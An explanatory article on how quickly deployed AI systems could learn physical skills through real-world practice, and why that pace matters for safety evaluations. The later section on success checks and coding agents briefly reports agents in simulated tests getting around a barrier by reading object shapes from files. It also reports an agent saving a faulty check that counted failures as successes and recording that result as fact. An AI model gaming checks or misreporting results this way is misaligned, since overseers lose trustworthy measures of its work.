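# Real-world trial and error as a limit on how fast deployed AI learns physical skills

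## The question and the quantities that decide it

In robot learning, machines acquire physical skills from data or practice instead of following motions programmed by an engineer. Most robots stop learning once the developer has trained the controller, tested it and shipped it. Some AI systems now keep learning after deployment, in the factory or home where people use them. How fast such a system could learn a physical skill that its developer never trained it for depends on how much practice the skill takes and how quickly a real machine can practise.

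### When a system has to learn on the job

A deployed system can sometimes do an unfamiliar physical task straight away, because what it learned elsewhere carries over. Researchers call this generalisation. Otherwise, it has to learn the task by practising.

Generalisation improved a great deal during 2026, though unevenly. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two controllers on a benchmark of new tasks in familiar simulated scenes. The controller that had learned by copying demonstrations succeeded in 0.75% of its attempts. The other, a language model that had practised in simulation and reasons in words before each movement, succeeded in 57.4%. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 42 simulated tasks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, with no robot training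 for the test. It ranked above all 40 robot controllers on the public leaderboard, but its average success rate was only 22.48%. It aligned blocks in half of its attempts, which the best listed controller never managed, but it failed every time at inserting tubes, where the best controller succeeded 59.3% of the time.

Practice on some tasks does not reliably carry over to others either. In the simulated experiments of *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on up to 64 tasks produced no generalisation to unseen tasks, which often had quite different layouts, motions and goals. So a robot must learn some things where it works. *Physical AI* (2026) argues more generally that training in advance cannot prepare a robot for everything it will meet in a long deployment. At least one company is building a business on robots that learn at work.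 According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), workers show the firm's robots a task, watch the attempt and correct it on the spot.

The pace of such learning matters for safety because much safety testing happens before release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that testers treat an AI system as fixed and so miss whatever it learns afterwards. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the same concern about rules that apply to the model as released. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that a test result has a "half-life" if the system keeps learning, meaning that the result becomes less reliable over time.

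The length of that half-life depends on the speed of learning. Suppose evaluators re-examine a deployed robot once a month for dangerous physical skills, meaning abilities to act on the physical world well enough to cause serious harm. If such a skill takes a year of practice, they have about a dozen chances to notice it developing, but if it takes a day, they will probably find it only after the robot has learned it.

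### An arm that keeps missing

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai et al., 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, explains the field through a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. For example, the arm might have to lift a mug but close its gripper a little to the left of the handle. A trial is one attempt, from the starting state to a judged outcome. The arm's policy is the controller, usually a neural network, that turns camera images, joint angles and force readings into the arm's next movement.

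The simplest way to obtain a policy is imitation. A person steers the arm through the task several times, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Small errors compound, because once the gripper has drifted into a position that no demonstration covered, the policy has no good example to reproduce and its next error tends to be larger. According to *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's paper on one of its own models, demonstrations alone can readily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but getting it to succeed every time is much harder.

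Few robot arms now learn a task from scratch. Developers first train a network on large existing datasets, a stage called pretraining, before the robot tries the task. A vision-language-action model is a pretrained policy that takes in images and an instruction (such as "lift the mug") and outputs robot movements.

Reinforcement learning adds practice, in which the arm tries different movements, each trial earns a score, and training favours the movements that scored well. Since the score often comes only at the end, the method also has to trace it back to the movement responsible. Physical Intelligence describes a robot that struggles to fit the handled coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at the wrong angle earlier. The company uses a second model to predict, moment by moment, how far the robot is from finishing. An increase in the predicted distance identifies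 the bad movement, even if the visible failure comes later. Learners differ widely in sample efficiency, or how few trials they need to reach a stated level of success.

Between trials, a person or a machine must return the mug and the arm to a usable starting state, a step called the reset. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), a robot practising egg-flipping keeps holding its spatula and moves back to its starting position by itself, and a person steps in only when the egg lands outside the pan. In the paper's scooping task, a person resets the scene if the container of candies runs low or too many spill on the table.

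Each trial also needs a success check, which is a person, sensor or program that judges whether the trial succeeded. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) largely left coding agents to write these checks. Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise programs by themselves. For inserting a pin into a hole, the agents wrote a check that combines the camera view, the height of the arm's tip and an estimate of force. A faulty check can do more harm than a slow one. Luo and colleagues cite a simulated experiment in which an agent saved a faulty checking program. Of 699 later attempts that the program judged successful, 91% were failures. The run finished at 4.6% success, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two sister runs without the program.

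### Where the learning stays

A deployed system can store what it learns in its weights (the adjustable numbers in its neural network), in its context (the model's input during the current session), or in notes and code saved outside the network. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw the same distinctions, partly by how long the system retains what it learned.

Physical Intelligence used its robots' practice to update their model's weights, and successes per hour more than doubled on some of the hardest tasks. Weight changes persist, but they require a training run, and new learning can overwrite old skills. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* gives this forgetting as the reason today's language models mostly keep their weights fixed during use.

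Learning in context needs no training run. If the last three grasps went left, a model that still has them in its input can aim further right on the fourth. The robot in *Any2Act* (2026) performs unfamiliar tasks from a demonstration in its context, provided that pretraining largely covered the skills involved. For new movements, or soft objects that change shape, the researchers adapt the model first. Not every capable model benefits from a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one per task and saw no overall gain, although in selected runs it corrected its own movements partway through an attempt. Such corrections are lost when the session ends unless the system stores them elsewhere.

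Notes and code persist after a session ends, without changing the model's weights. Xiao and colleagues had their coding agents write down what they had learned from working out how to train a robot to insert pins. Adding those notes to the instructions for a new task, seating a graphics card in its socket, let the agents reach a high success rate on that task too. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) treats the choice between frozen weights and self-written programs as the main dividing line in robot learning.

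Where a system stores what it learns matters a good deal for oversight. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory and retrieval from learning in the strict sense, because an overseer can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. The distinction is reasonable for repair but a weaker guide to what a system can become able to do. The pin-insertion notes made later learning easier without changing the language model that wrote them, so a rule based only on changes to that model's weights would have missed the gain.

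### The time formula

The time T that a system needs to learn a skill by physical practice is roughly

T = N(t + r) / (m u) + D

where

- N is the number of trials needed to reach a stated level of success;
- t is the time the robot spends acting in each trial;
- r is the time for the reset and the success check;
- m is the number of robots practising at once;
- u is robot utilisation, the share of elapsed time in which a robot is actually running trials;
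- D is the time lost to damage and repair.

Resets and checks count here as part of a trial, so u drops below 1 only when a robot stands idle. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, robots stood idle while the coding agents read logs, wrote and debugged code, or waited for the language model to respond.

Suppose the mug takes 600 trials, each with 20 seconds of movement and 40 seconds of resetting and judging, on one arm with a utilisation of 0.5 and 2 hours of repairs. The trials take 600 × 60 = 36,000 seconds, or 10 hours. Idle time doubles this to 20 hours, and repairs bring it to 22. With eight arms and the same 2 hours of repairs, the 20 hours fall to 2.5 and the total to 4.5.

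With a single arm, a learner that needed half as many trials would finish in 12 hours. The original learner would also finish in 12 hours if the reset and check took 10 seconds instead of 40, or if the arm never stood idle. Routine engineering can therefore save a lot of time without any improvement in the learning method.

N is the difficult term because it may be unknown in advance. Tang and colleagues scored each simulated attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure, and their training method compares attempts within a group. When every attempt in a group fails, the method has no difference to learn from and discards the group. Before training, their model succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the benchmark's longer tasks. If each trial has an independent chance p of success, the first success takes 1/p trials on average, or 250 trials at 0.4%. At the single arm's pace of one trial every two minutes,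 that would take more than eight hours. If p is zero, this kind of practice never produces a success to learn from.

Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by starting the model on easier tasks, and its success rate on the longer ones rose to 39.0% before it had practised any of them. N therefore depends on both the learner and the task, and earlier experience can reduce it.

The answer also depends on the standard of success. Xiao and colleagues required 50 successes in a row on pin insertion. A policy with a 90% success rate would pass such a test about 0.5% of the time, while one with a 99% success rate would pass about 60% of the time.

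Finally, N may change with m. Eight arms that start together make eight attempts before any can use the others' results, which may raise the total number of trials, but they can also try different ideas, which may lower it. Utilisation can change too. When Xiao and colleagues used eight robots instead of one, the learning time on one task fell from about five hours to two, well short of an eightfold reduction, and on another task each robot worked for a smaller share of the time.

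### How a physical trial differs from a software test

For a program that improves other programs, most of these terms are close to zero or easy to change. A coding agent can run a test, read the result, restore the earlier version and try again, on as many machines as its budget allows. Luo and colleagues compare the two kinds of practice, and most of the differences they list correspond to a term in the formula.

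| Condition | Software test | Physical trial | Term affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the outcome | Executable tests, scores, model judges | Sensors, people, learned detectors | r, and N when the check is wrong |
| Cost of an attempt | Computation | Computation plus robot time, supervision and wear | t, m, D |
| Starting again | Often a fresh process | A reset routine or a person | r |
| Undoing a mistake | Often a restored snapshot | Restored software, though damage may persist | D |
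| Drift | Changing tasks, tools and test sets | Also changing objects, calibration and hardware | N |

Software tests can mislead, since a program can come to fit them without doing the job. Physical tests have a further problem that no single row of the table shows. A robot's sensors record only part of what happened, and the same movement can end differently from one trial to the next. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that any proposed change therefore needs repeated trials before anyone can tell whether it helped. Xiao and colleagues saw this effect when they gave three coding agents the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and contact varied between trials and between machines.

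It is disputed whether this is a real limit. One view is that the need for physical trials caps how fast any deployed system can acquire a dangerous physical skill, however intelligent it is, because each trial takes time, causes wear and risks breakage. The opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out most of what the trials would teach it from existing data, simulation and reasoning, reducing N to a few trials and nearly removing the cap.

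## How many trials a skill takes

The dispute is largely about N. Values measured in robot experiments since 2018 range from more than half a million trials to about a hundred. Better algorithms explain part of that range, and differences in the tasks and in how much help the robots had explain the rest.

### Defining sample efficiency

A statement about sample efficiency is exact only if it includes the learner's starting and final success rates. N is the number of trials the learner takes to get from one to the other. A robot arm that already lifts a mug in 40% of its trials and an arm that has never lifted one might both reach 95%, but their trial counts would measure different kinds of learning.

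A robot that learns from scratch starts with mostly random movements and no examples of success. A robot that refines a pretrained skill already succeeds some of the time and practises to become reliable. A robot can also have a capable policy that never produces the movement a new task requires. It may then be worse off than a beginner, because it tends to repeat the movements it knows, while a beginner's random movements could happen upon the right one. In an example from the survey by Luo and colleagues, an arm's policy never produces the motion that would recover a missed grasp.

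The number of trials also depends on what success rate counts as having learned the skill, and a short test measures that rate only roughly. *EXPO-FT* reports 30 successes in 30 test trials on every task, but a policy with a true success rate of 90% would get that score on any one task about 4% of the time. Most papers report practice in minutes or in control steps (the individual movement commands a policy issues many times a second), so readers often have to work out the number of trials.

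### What a learner can get from one trial

Suppose the success check returns only pass or fail. If the chance of success is p, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail trial yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and only when the success rate p is 0.5. At a success rate of 0.4%, where Tang and colleagues' model started on its longer tasks, a trial yields about 0.04 bits on average, since the result is nearly always the expected failure. At 99%, it yields about 0.08 bits. Robots therefore learn slowly from pass-or-fail practice when they almost always fail or almost always succeed.

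The number of bits needed to learn a skill sets a minimum number of trials. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 equally likely ways of holding the mug works. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Ten trials would be enough only if each one ruled out half of the remaining grips. An arm that tests one grip at a time rules out only one per failure and needs about 500 trials on average.

The robot's sensors record far more than whether a trial succeeded. In *EXPO-FT*, two cameras each deliver a 224-by-224-pixel image ten times a second, together about 24 million bits per second before compression. Nearly all of this is redundant, because the table looks the same from one frame to the next. But the images of a missed grasp also show how far the gripper was from the mug's handle and which way the mug slid. A learner that can use those details can correct its aim after one failure instead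 of trying another grip at random.

Human help can also give the learner more information than whether an attempt succeeded. When a person takes over the arm for a few seconds, the learner gets a good movement for every control step in that time. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this help in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, combines reinforcement learning with 20 to 30 demonstrations and human corrections during practice. It reached a 100% success rate on each of three tasks: inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it reached 48%, 0% and 100%. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it scored 0% on every task.

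A pass-or-fail result gives a learner at most one bit of information, but how useful that bit is depends on what the learner already knows. If a learner has two complete strategies and needs to know which one works, a single trial can be enough. A beginner would have to build both strategies first.

### From months of grasping to minutes of walking

In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms practised picking objects out of bins, making more than 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, in about 800 robot hours. A trial counted as a success if the gripper ended up holding an object above a set height, which the robots checked by dropping the object and comparing camera images. A network learned to estimate, from a camera image and a candidate movement, how likely the grasp was to eventually succeed. To choose a movement, the program sampled 64 candidates, kept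 the six with the highest estimates, sampled again around those six and took the best.

Even this project needed a hand-written program to collect its first data, because random movement would almost never have produced a grasp. The program succeeded 15 to 30% of the time, and the learned policy took over once it reached 50%. Training on the stored grasps alone gave 87% success on objects that the robots had never handled. Another 28,000 grasps, which the policy made while it was still training, raised this to 96%. Adding about 5% more data thus removed more than two thirds of the failures, probably because the new trials exposed the policy's own mistakes. The total is much larger than later figures, but these robots were learning to pick up unfamiliar objects in general, while most later experiments practise one task with one set of objects.

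In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk without demonstrations or simulated practice. It needed fewer than 20,000 control steps, or about 17 minutes of data at 20 steps a second, and the whole process took 20 minutes. After five minutes the robot inched forward unsteadily. After ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and after fifteen it had settled on a more cautious gait. Separate runs on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail took about as long. An earlier team with a simpler robot had needed 160,000 steps and about two hours.

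Walking is a favourable case because the robot received a score for its forward speed at every control step, 20 times a second, instead of once per trial. Smith and colleagues also restricted how far each joint could move, and in their simulated tests the robot made no progress without that restriction. To get more out of the data, the algorithm updated the network that predicts future scores 20 times after every movement, where common practice had been once.

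*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) used the sensor record more fully. Its robots learned a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, and the policy trained on large numbers of attempts predicted by the model while the real robot kept moving. The same type of four-legged robot, starting on its back, learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a separate program to set it back on its feet.

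Wu and colleagues also had two arms learn from camera images to move objects between bins, which took eight hours on one arm and ten on the other. The first arm made little progress for two hours because it earned a reward only when it happened to grasp something. The designers had already narrowed its search by letting the arm move up and down only while it held an object and by having the gripper open automatically above the correct bin. Even so, two standard algorithms without a world model learned only to grasp the objects and drop them back where they came from.

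### Faster manipulation since 2024

A robot fitting a plug into a socket gets no natural score at each step, so researchers have looked for other sources of information. *SERL* (2024) combined pass-or-fail practice with 20 demonstrations. A second university set up the software independently, and its robot arm took 19 minutes to learn to insert a peg, then succeeded in all 100 tests.

HIL-SERL added human corrections and took on harder tasks. Training to 100% success took one to two and a half hours for nearly all of them, but six hours for fitting a flexible timing belt onto its pulleys with two arms. Policies that imitated people without reinforcement learning averaged 49.7% success, mostly with a similar amount of human help.

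*ConRFT* (2025) started from a small pretrained vision-language-action model. Average success on eight tasks, including putting bread in a toaster and fitting a wheel to a chair, rose from 39.4% to 96.3%. Practice averaged 48.8 minutes per task. The paper's text gives a range of 45 to 90 minutes, but its results include runs of 15 and 30 minutes. A session of 45 to 60 minutes contained about 80 to 120 trials, so a task took roughly a hundred trials. HIL-SERL, which has no robot pretraining, reached 31.9% in the same number of trials.

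*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) changed how a robot uses human corrections. For each recorded situation, a second network estimates whether the current policy's movement or a recorded one, often a human correction, would lead to a better outcome. The policy then learns to copy the movement rated better. As the policy improves, the network more often rates the policy's own movements as better. On picking up a USB plug and inserting it, the method reached 99% in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%.

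This tenfold gain is uncertain for two reasons. Luo, Xu and colleagues needed 2.5 hours for a similar USB task, half the time HIL-SERL took in Wang and Wang's comparison. Each of the six methods also had the same final success rate on the real robot as in the paper's simulated peg-insertion test, to the percentage point, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A substantial speed-up since 2024 is still plausible, because other groups have found one using different methods.

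One of them, *EXPO-FT*, builds on Physical Intelligence's pretrained π0.5 model and adds a small network that proposes limited adjustments to the model's movements. Another network then picks the most promising of the original and adjusted movements. The robots reached their perfect test scores after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data, with human corrections along the way.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, the same group (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) then trained robots on fast-moving tasks: balancing a ping-pong ball on a plate, picking a block off a turning plate, taking an object from another robot's moving arm, and kicking a ball past a moving defender. With at most ten minutes of practice data per task and no corrections, average success rose from 42% to 97%. An algorithm without the pretrained model averaged 15% and never succeeded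 on two of the tasks.

Researchers have also reduced the number of demonstrations a robot needs. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents AutoSERL, which uses one demonstration and replaces human corrections with automatic ones. On five of six tasks, it reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which started with 20 demonstrations. On USB insertion, it succeeded in all 50 tests, while SERL succeeded in 20 of 50 after the same training time.

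In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught a robot 1,000 everyday tasks with no practice trials. People demonstrated each task once, which took less than 24 hours in total, or under a minute and a half per task. To perform a task, the robot looks up the most relevant demonstration, lines its gripper up with the object in the same way, and carries out the demonstrated movement. The method depends on the new situation being similar enough to a demonstrated one, and it gives the robot no way to improve through repetition.

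### Learning from deployment, step by step

Physical Intelligence developed its RECAP method for longer jobs, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. It works as follows.

1. The company pretrains a general robot model on data from many tasks. A value function, the second model that predicts how far the robot is from finishing, makes it possible to distinguish good movements from bad ones at this stage.
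2. People demonstrate the particular job, and the model trains on their demonstrations.
3. Robots do the job. When one makes a large mistake, an expert takes over by remote control and shows it how to recover. Otherwise the robot carries on alone and receives a score for the outcome.
4. The value function labels each movement by how much it changed the predicted distance to the finish. Researchers call this change the advantage.
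5. The model trains on all of the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the program asks the model for movements with a high advantage.

The last step makes failures useful. If the model simply copied its earlier attempts, it would learn to repeat its mistakes, but discarding the failures would waste most of the information in them. With labels, a failed attempt at inserting the coffee holder still provides examples of good reaching and bad gripping.

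After this training, failure rates fell by half or more on some tasks, and one robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. until 11:30 p.m. The company expects demonstrations to define new behaviours, corrections to refine the strategy, and the robot's own practice to perfect the result. On that view, practice mainly improves what a person has already shown the robot how to do.

### What came before the clock started

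The shortest practice times belong to robots that had a good deal of help beforehand.

| Work | Before practice | Corrections during practice | Amount of practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | Hand-written grasping program | No | About 608,000 grasps | 96% on new objects |
| Smith and colleagues | Borrowed reset policy, settings tuned in simulation | No | 20 minutes | Walking |
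| Wu and colleagues, legged robot | Hand-designed score for posture and speed | No | 1 hour | Standing up and walking |
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | Pretrained vision network, 20 to 30 demonstrations | On most tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours on nearly all tasks | 100% |
| *ConRFT* | Pretrained robot model, 20 to 30 demonstrations | Yes | 15 to 90 minutes | 96.3% |
| Wang and Wang | 20 demonstrations | Yes | 30 minutes | 99% |
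| *EXPO-FT* | Pretrained robot model, tuned to about 40% where necessary | Yes | 19.1 minutes on average | 30 out of 30 |
| Dong and colleagues | Pretrained robot model, tuned to about 30% or more | No | Up to 10 minutes | 97% |

So the recent speed is partly due to pretraining. The clearest evidence is the comparison in *ConRFT*, where both methods had the same number of trials with human corrections and the one with a pretrained model finished 64 percentage points ahead. But pretraining doesn't explain all of the speed. The peg-insertion robot in *SERL* needed only 19 minutes with 20 demonstrations, and the walking robot had neither demonstrations nor a pretrained walking policy.

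How much practice a skill takes depends heavily on the starting success rate. In *EXPO-FT*, if the pretrained model does badly on a task, people collect demonstrations and the model trains on them until it succeeds about 40% of the time. *EXPO-FT* counts practice time only from that point, which leaves out the slow search for a first success. At a 40% success rate, a pass-or-fail result carries 0.97 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1 bit and about 25 times as much as at 0.4%.

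The quoted minutes also leave out the work of setting up each task. Someone has to position the cameras, build a success check and arrange the resets. Luo, Xu and colleagues collected the examples for a typical success check in about five minutes, but writing a reliable rule for counting candies in a scoop probably takes an engineer longer than the robot spends practising. The papers also measure time differently. *EXPO-FT* counts minutes of robot data, which can be fewer than the minutes that pass in the laboratory. In their simulated tests, Wang and Wang count time from the first saved version of the policy for every method except HIL-SERL, for which they count the whole run.

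Some of these omissions matter more than others for a system already in use. Its developer has already finished the pretraining, so the learning time can fairly exclude it. But someone has to supply demonstrations, corrections and resets while the system learns the new skill. An owner who wants a robot to learn can provide all of these, but a system trying to learn without anyone's cooperation would have to find substitutes. The ten-minute results of Dong and colleagues come closest to that situation because nobody corrected the robot, but the researchers still prepared demonstrations and a person reset the scene.

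### When more practice helps less

More practice does not always produce more skill. The survey by Luo and colleagues cites Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), who found that when a robot trained on additional data it had collected itself, the gains were often modest, they levelled off, and performance could get worse.

This seems to conflict with *QT-Opt*, where a small amount of extra practice removed most of the remaining failures. The difference is probably in what the new data contain. A robot learns little from recording more grasps that it already makes well, because the results are predictable. Practice helps more when it exposes errors and the training method can link them to the movements that caused them. RECAP's labels and human corrections serve that purpose. In the time formula, N therefore has no finite value for some combinations of learner and target. If a robot levels off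 at 80%, no number of further trials of the same kind will bring it to 99%.

Practice on one task can also shorten practice on the next. In experiments with ACCRUE, a method for carrying experience forward, earlier tasks reduced the training time on later ones by 31.0 to 68.5%. A task that takes an hour to learn on its own would then take between 19 and 41 minutes. A robot that has practised many tasks could therefore learn a related skill considerably faster than its first results suggest, though it would still need real trials.

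### Skills that pretraining did not include

HIL-SERL shows that a robot can learn an unusual skill in little more than an hour if people demonstrate it. In one task, an arm holding a whip had to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower without toppling the rest. The system had no robot pretraining, so it could not have learned the skill beforehand. Luo, Xu and colleagues gave it 30 demonstrations and no corrections, and it reached 100% success after an hour and a quarter of practice. A policy that only imitated 50 demonstrations succeeded 8% of the time.

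The evidence on learning without demonstrations is mixed. The legged robots learned to walk from nothing, and the arms in *DayDreamer* learned to sort objects in eight to ten hours. In both cases, the designers set up the task so that clumsy early movements sometimes earned a reward. On the three HIL-SERL tasks, where only complete success counted, the robot that had no human examples never succeeded. It might have succeeded with more trials, but there is no measured N for those tasks without human help.

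The ten- and twenty-minute results are weak evidence about this case because those robots could already do the task some of the time. The adjustment network in *EXPO-FT* can change the pretrained model's movements only within a fixed limit. This helps when a gripper closes slightly to the left of the handle, but much less when the task needs a movement unlike any the model produces. That movement has to come from demonstrations or corrections.

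Longer tasks make the first success harder to find. Suppose a task has three stages, and the robot gets through each one by luck in a tenth of its attempts. It will complete all three about once in 1,000 trials. If it can practise each stage separately, it needs about ten trials per stage, or 30 in total, to succeed once at each. Luo, Xu and colleagues similarly trained three steps of an IKEA shelf assembly separately and joined them with scripted movements. The robot then built the shelf in ten out of ten attempts, but people had chosen the steps and demonstrated each of them. None of these experiments measured how many trials a system would need if it had to find the steps and the first successes by itself.

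## How long each trial takes, and what more robots buy

A task that needs a hundred trials might take ten minutes or several days to learn, depending on how long each trial lasts, how much of the day robots spend on trials, and how many robots share the work.

### Why trials cannot run at the speed of software

A faster processor shortens a software test, but it doesn't speed up the physical events in a robot's trial. A cup dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land, whatever computer controls the robot. *KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robot maker Humanoid, explains why the company cannot simply play back a learned movement at higher speed. A gripper has a maximum closing speed and a joint has a maximum acceleration. If the policy runs too fast for them, the arm starts to pull back before the fingers have closed on the object.

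Within those limits, practice can make trials shorter, because a robot that learns by copying people starts at their pace and can then get faster. The company Humanoid reports that reinforcement learning made one robot 42% faster at moving steel bearing rings onto a conveyor, and more than doubled the rate at which another lifted crates with both arms.

A model's thinking time also lengthens each trial if the robot has to wait for it. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let language models control a two-armed robot either by writing a program in advance or by choosing commands live. GPT-6 Astra's average score on five tasks was 41% with programs and 88% with live control. But live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 minutes for programs. At those lengths, even with no resets, 12 hours would fit about 190 program attempts or 56 live ones.

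### Fifteen minutes of practice in two hours

For many tasks, movement takes up less than half of the elapsed time. The clearest figures come from *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for improving the most delicate moments of a task, such as pushing a network cable into its socket. The researchers started with a large pretrained vision-language-action model that could pick up the cable but was slow and clumsy at the socket. Retraining billions of weights after every few attempts would have taken too much computation and too many trials, so they trained a much smaller model to edit the large model's movements.

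They first used a few demonstrations to train an extra network that compresses the large model's internal description of the scene into one short list of numbers, the RL token. A second network has to rebuild the full description from that list, so the list must keep the important details. They then froze the large model. During practice, the large model proposes a short sequence of movements, and a small network called the actor edits this sequence using the RL token and the robot's joint positions. Another small network, the critic, estimates how likely the edited sequence is to lead to success. The critic learns from stored attempts that a person has marked as successes or failures.

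Training pushes the actor towards sequences that the critic rates highly and penalizes it for deviating from the original proposal. The program sometimes leaves the proposal out of the actor's input so that the actor doesn't just copy it. Both networks are small enough to update hundreds of times a second on the robot itself.

The method raised success on a difficult screw-driving task from 20% to 65%. On the cable task, the median attempt fell from 228 control steps (about 4.6 seconds) to 66 (about 1.3 seconds). The median for a person steering the robot was 146 steps.

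Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the cable training used 15 minutes of robot data but took two hours in total. Resets and other overhead took the remaining 105 minutes. If attempts typically lasted 1.3 to 4.6 seconds, the robot made roughly 200 to 700 of them, with about 10 to 30 seconds of overhead per attempt. Halving the overhead would have saved more than 50 minutes, while an infinitely fast arm would have saved at most 15.

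Some tasks hardly need a reset. A number pad is ready for the next attempt as soon as the fingers lift, and in *SEAR* a robot hand learned within two and a half hours to type random digits on one at more than five keys a second. For the two-armed robot's tasks, the language models also had to learn the reset, such as taking the banana back out of the bowl.

Automatic resets save labour but can make practice too easy. The models could stop practising a task after ten successes in a row, and six practice runs reached that point. Only one of the six resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes set up by a person, and two succeeded in only four. When one model practised pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of 64 starting positions required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. A quick reset that always leaves the block in a convenient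 position therefore reduces r but may leave the robot without the skill.

### Success checks that give the wrong answer

A person can judge most attempts at a glance, but that limits learning to the person's working hours. The usual substitute is a vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. It scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model recognises. Guessing gives 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77.

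The detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly. Detectors trained to spot robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. Cropping the image to the part that mattered raised the best detector's score by only 2.3 percentage points. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But the videos also limit the detectors, because the gap that determines success may cover only a few dozen pixels.

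A robot that rarely succeeds can end up repeating mostly mistakes if it learns from the attempts that a check with an accuracy of 0.77 marks as successful. Suppose the check correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 trials. The check passes 77 of the 100 successes and 207 of the 900 failures, so 73% of the attempts it passes are failures.

Errors in checking whether a trial succeeded also reduce the information each trial provides. When a robot succeeds half of the time, a perfect check yields 1 bit per trial. A check with error rate e yields 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the entropy formula from the previous section. For e = 0.23, that is about 0.22 bits, so the robot needs at least four times as many trials to collect the same information. With a check accuracy of 0.60, a trial yields only 0.03 bits.

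Even this assumes that the errors are random. Navasardyan and colleagues found a systematic bias towards declaring success when the images were ambiguous, and running more trials does not remove a bias. The checking program in Luo and colleagues' survey that was wrong about 91% of the attempts it passed came from the simulated part of *SEAR*. A language model had tuned the program on 16 attempts, including three failures in which the object happened not to move. The program then counted nearly any movement as success. Its result also determined when to stop trying, so 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The model recorded the program's result in its notes as a fact, which carried over to every later session.

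A robot can pass the check on every step of a task and still fail the task. In *ReSkill* (2026), a robot program for putting tools away succeeded in 176 of 202 late attempts, but 24 of the 26 failed attempts had passed every step check. A check can also detect a failure but indicate the wrong cause. In an example from *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), which analyses 123 rounds of automated skill learning, an arm stops short of an object but the log records a lack of grasp contact, so the coding agent works on the grip instead of the reach.

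Correct checks can still give a false impression of progress if conditions change. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average score rose from about 0.6 to 0.75 during training. The company also ran the original, untrained policy in about a tenth of the trials, and its score rose just as much. Something in the surroundings had made the task easier. Comparisons like this take robot time, but without one the company would have credited the improvement to training.

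### Coding agents that run the whole cycle

Xiao and colleagues tried to remove people from the repeated part of this work. In their system, ENPIRE, people help once at the start of each task, and coding agents then run the experiments.

In the setup stage, the agents write three kinds of program under human guidance. The first keeps the arms within safe limits and ends the trial as a failure if the arms cross those limits. The second checks whether the trial succeeded. For the zip-tie task, people supplied a few minutes of labelled examples, and an agent wrote a program that uses two cameras to check whether the strap passes through the head. Each check takes under 150 milliseconds. The third resets the scene. For the graphics-card task, it finds the card and its slot in the camera image, pulls the card out while measuring the grip, and carries it to a waiting position.

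The resets often return the robot directly to the hardest part of the task, such as holding a pin just above its hole. Each trial is then shorter, and the robot spends more of its practice on the part where it fails.

Agents cannot change these programs once people have approved them, so an agent cannot raise its score by weakening the check. Agents in *SEAR*'s simulated tests did get around a similar barrier by reading object shapes from files.

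In the second stage, each agent repeatedly reads research papers, proposes a change, edits the training code or the control program, runs trials on the robot, and studies the videos and logs. It keeps changes that raise the success rate. The agents may use any method, including imitation, reinforcement learning and hand-written rules. The tasks are pushing the T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card, and fastening and cutting zip ties.

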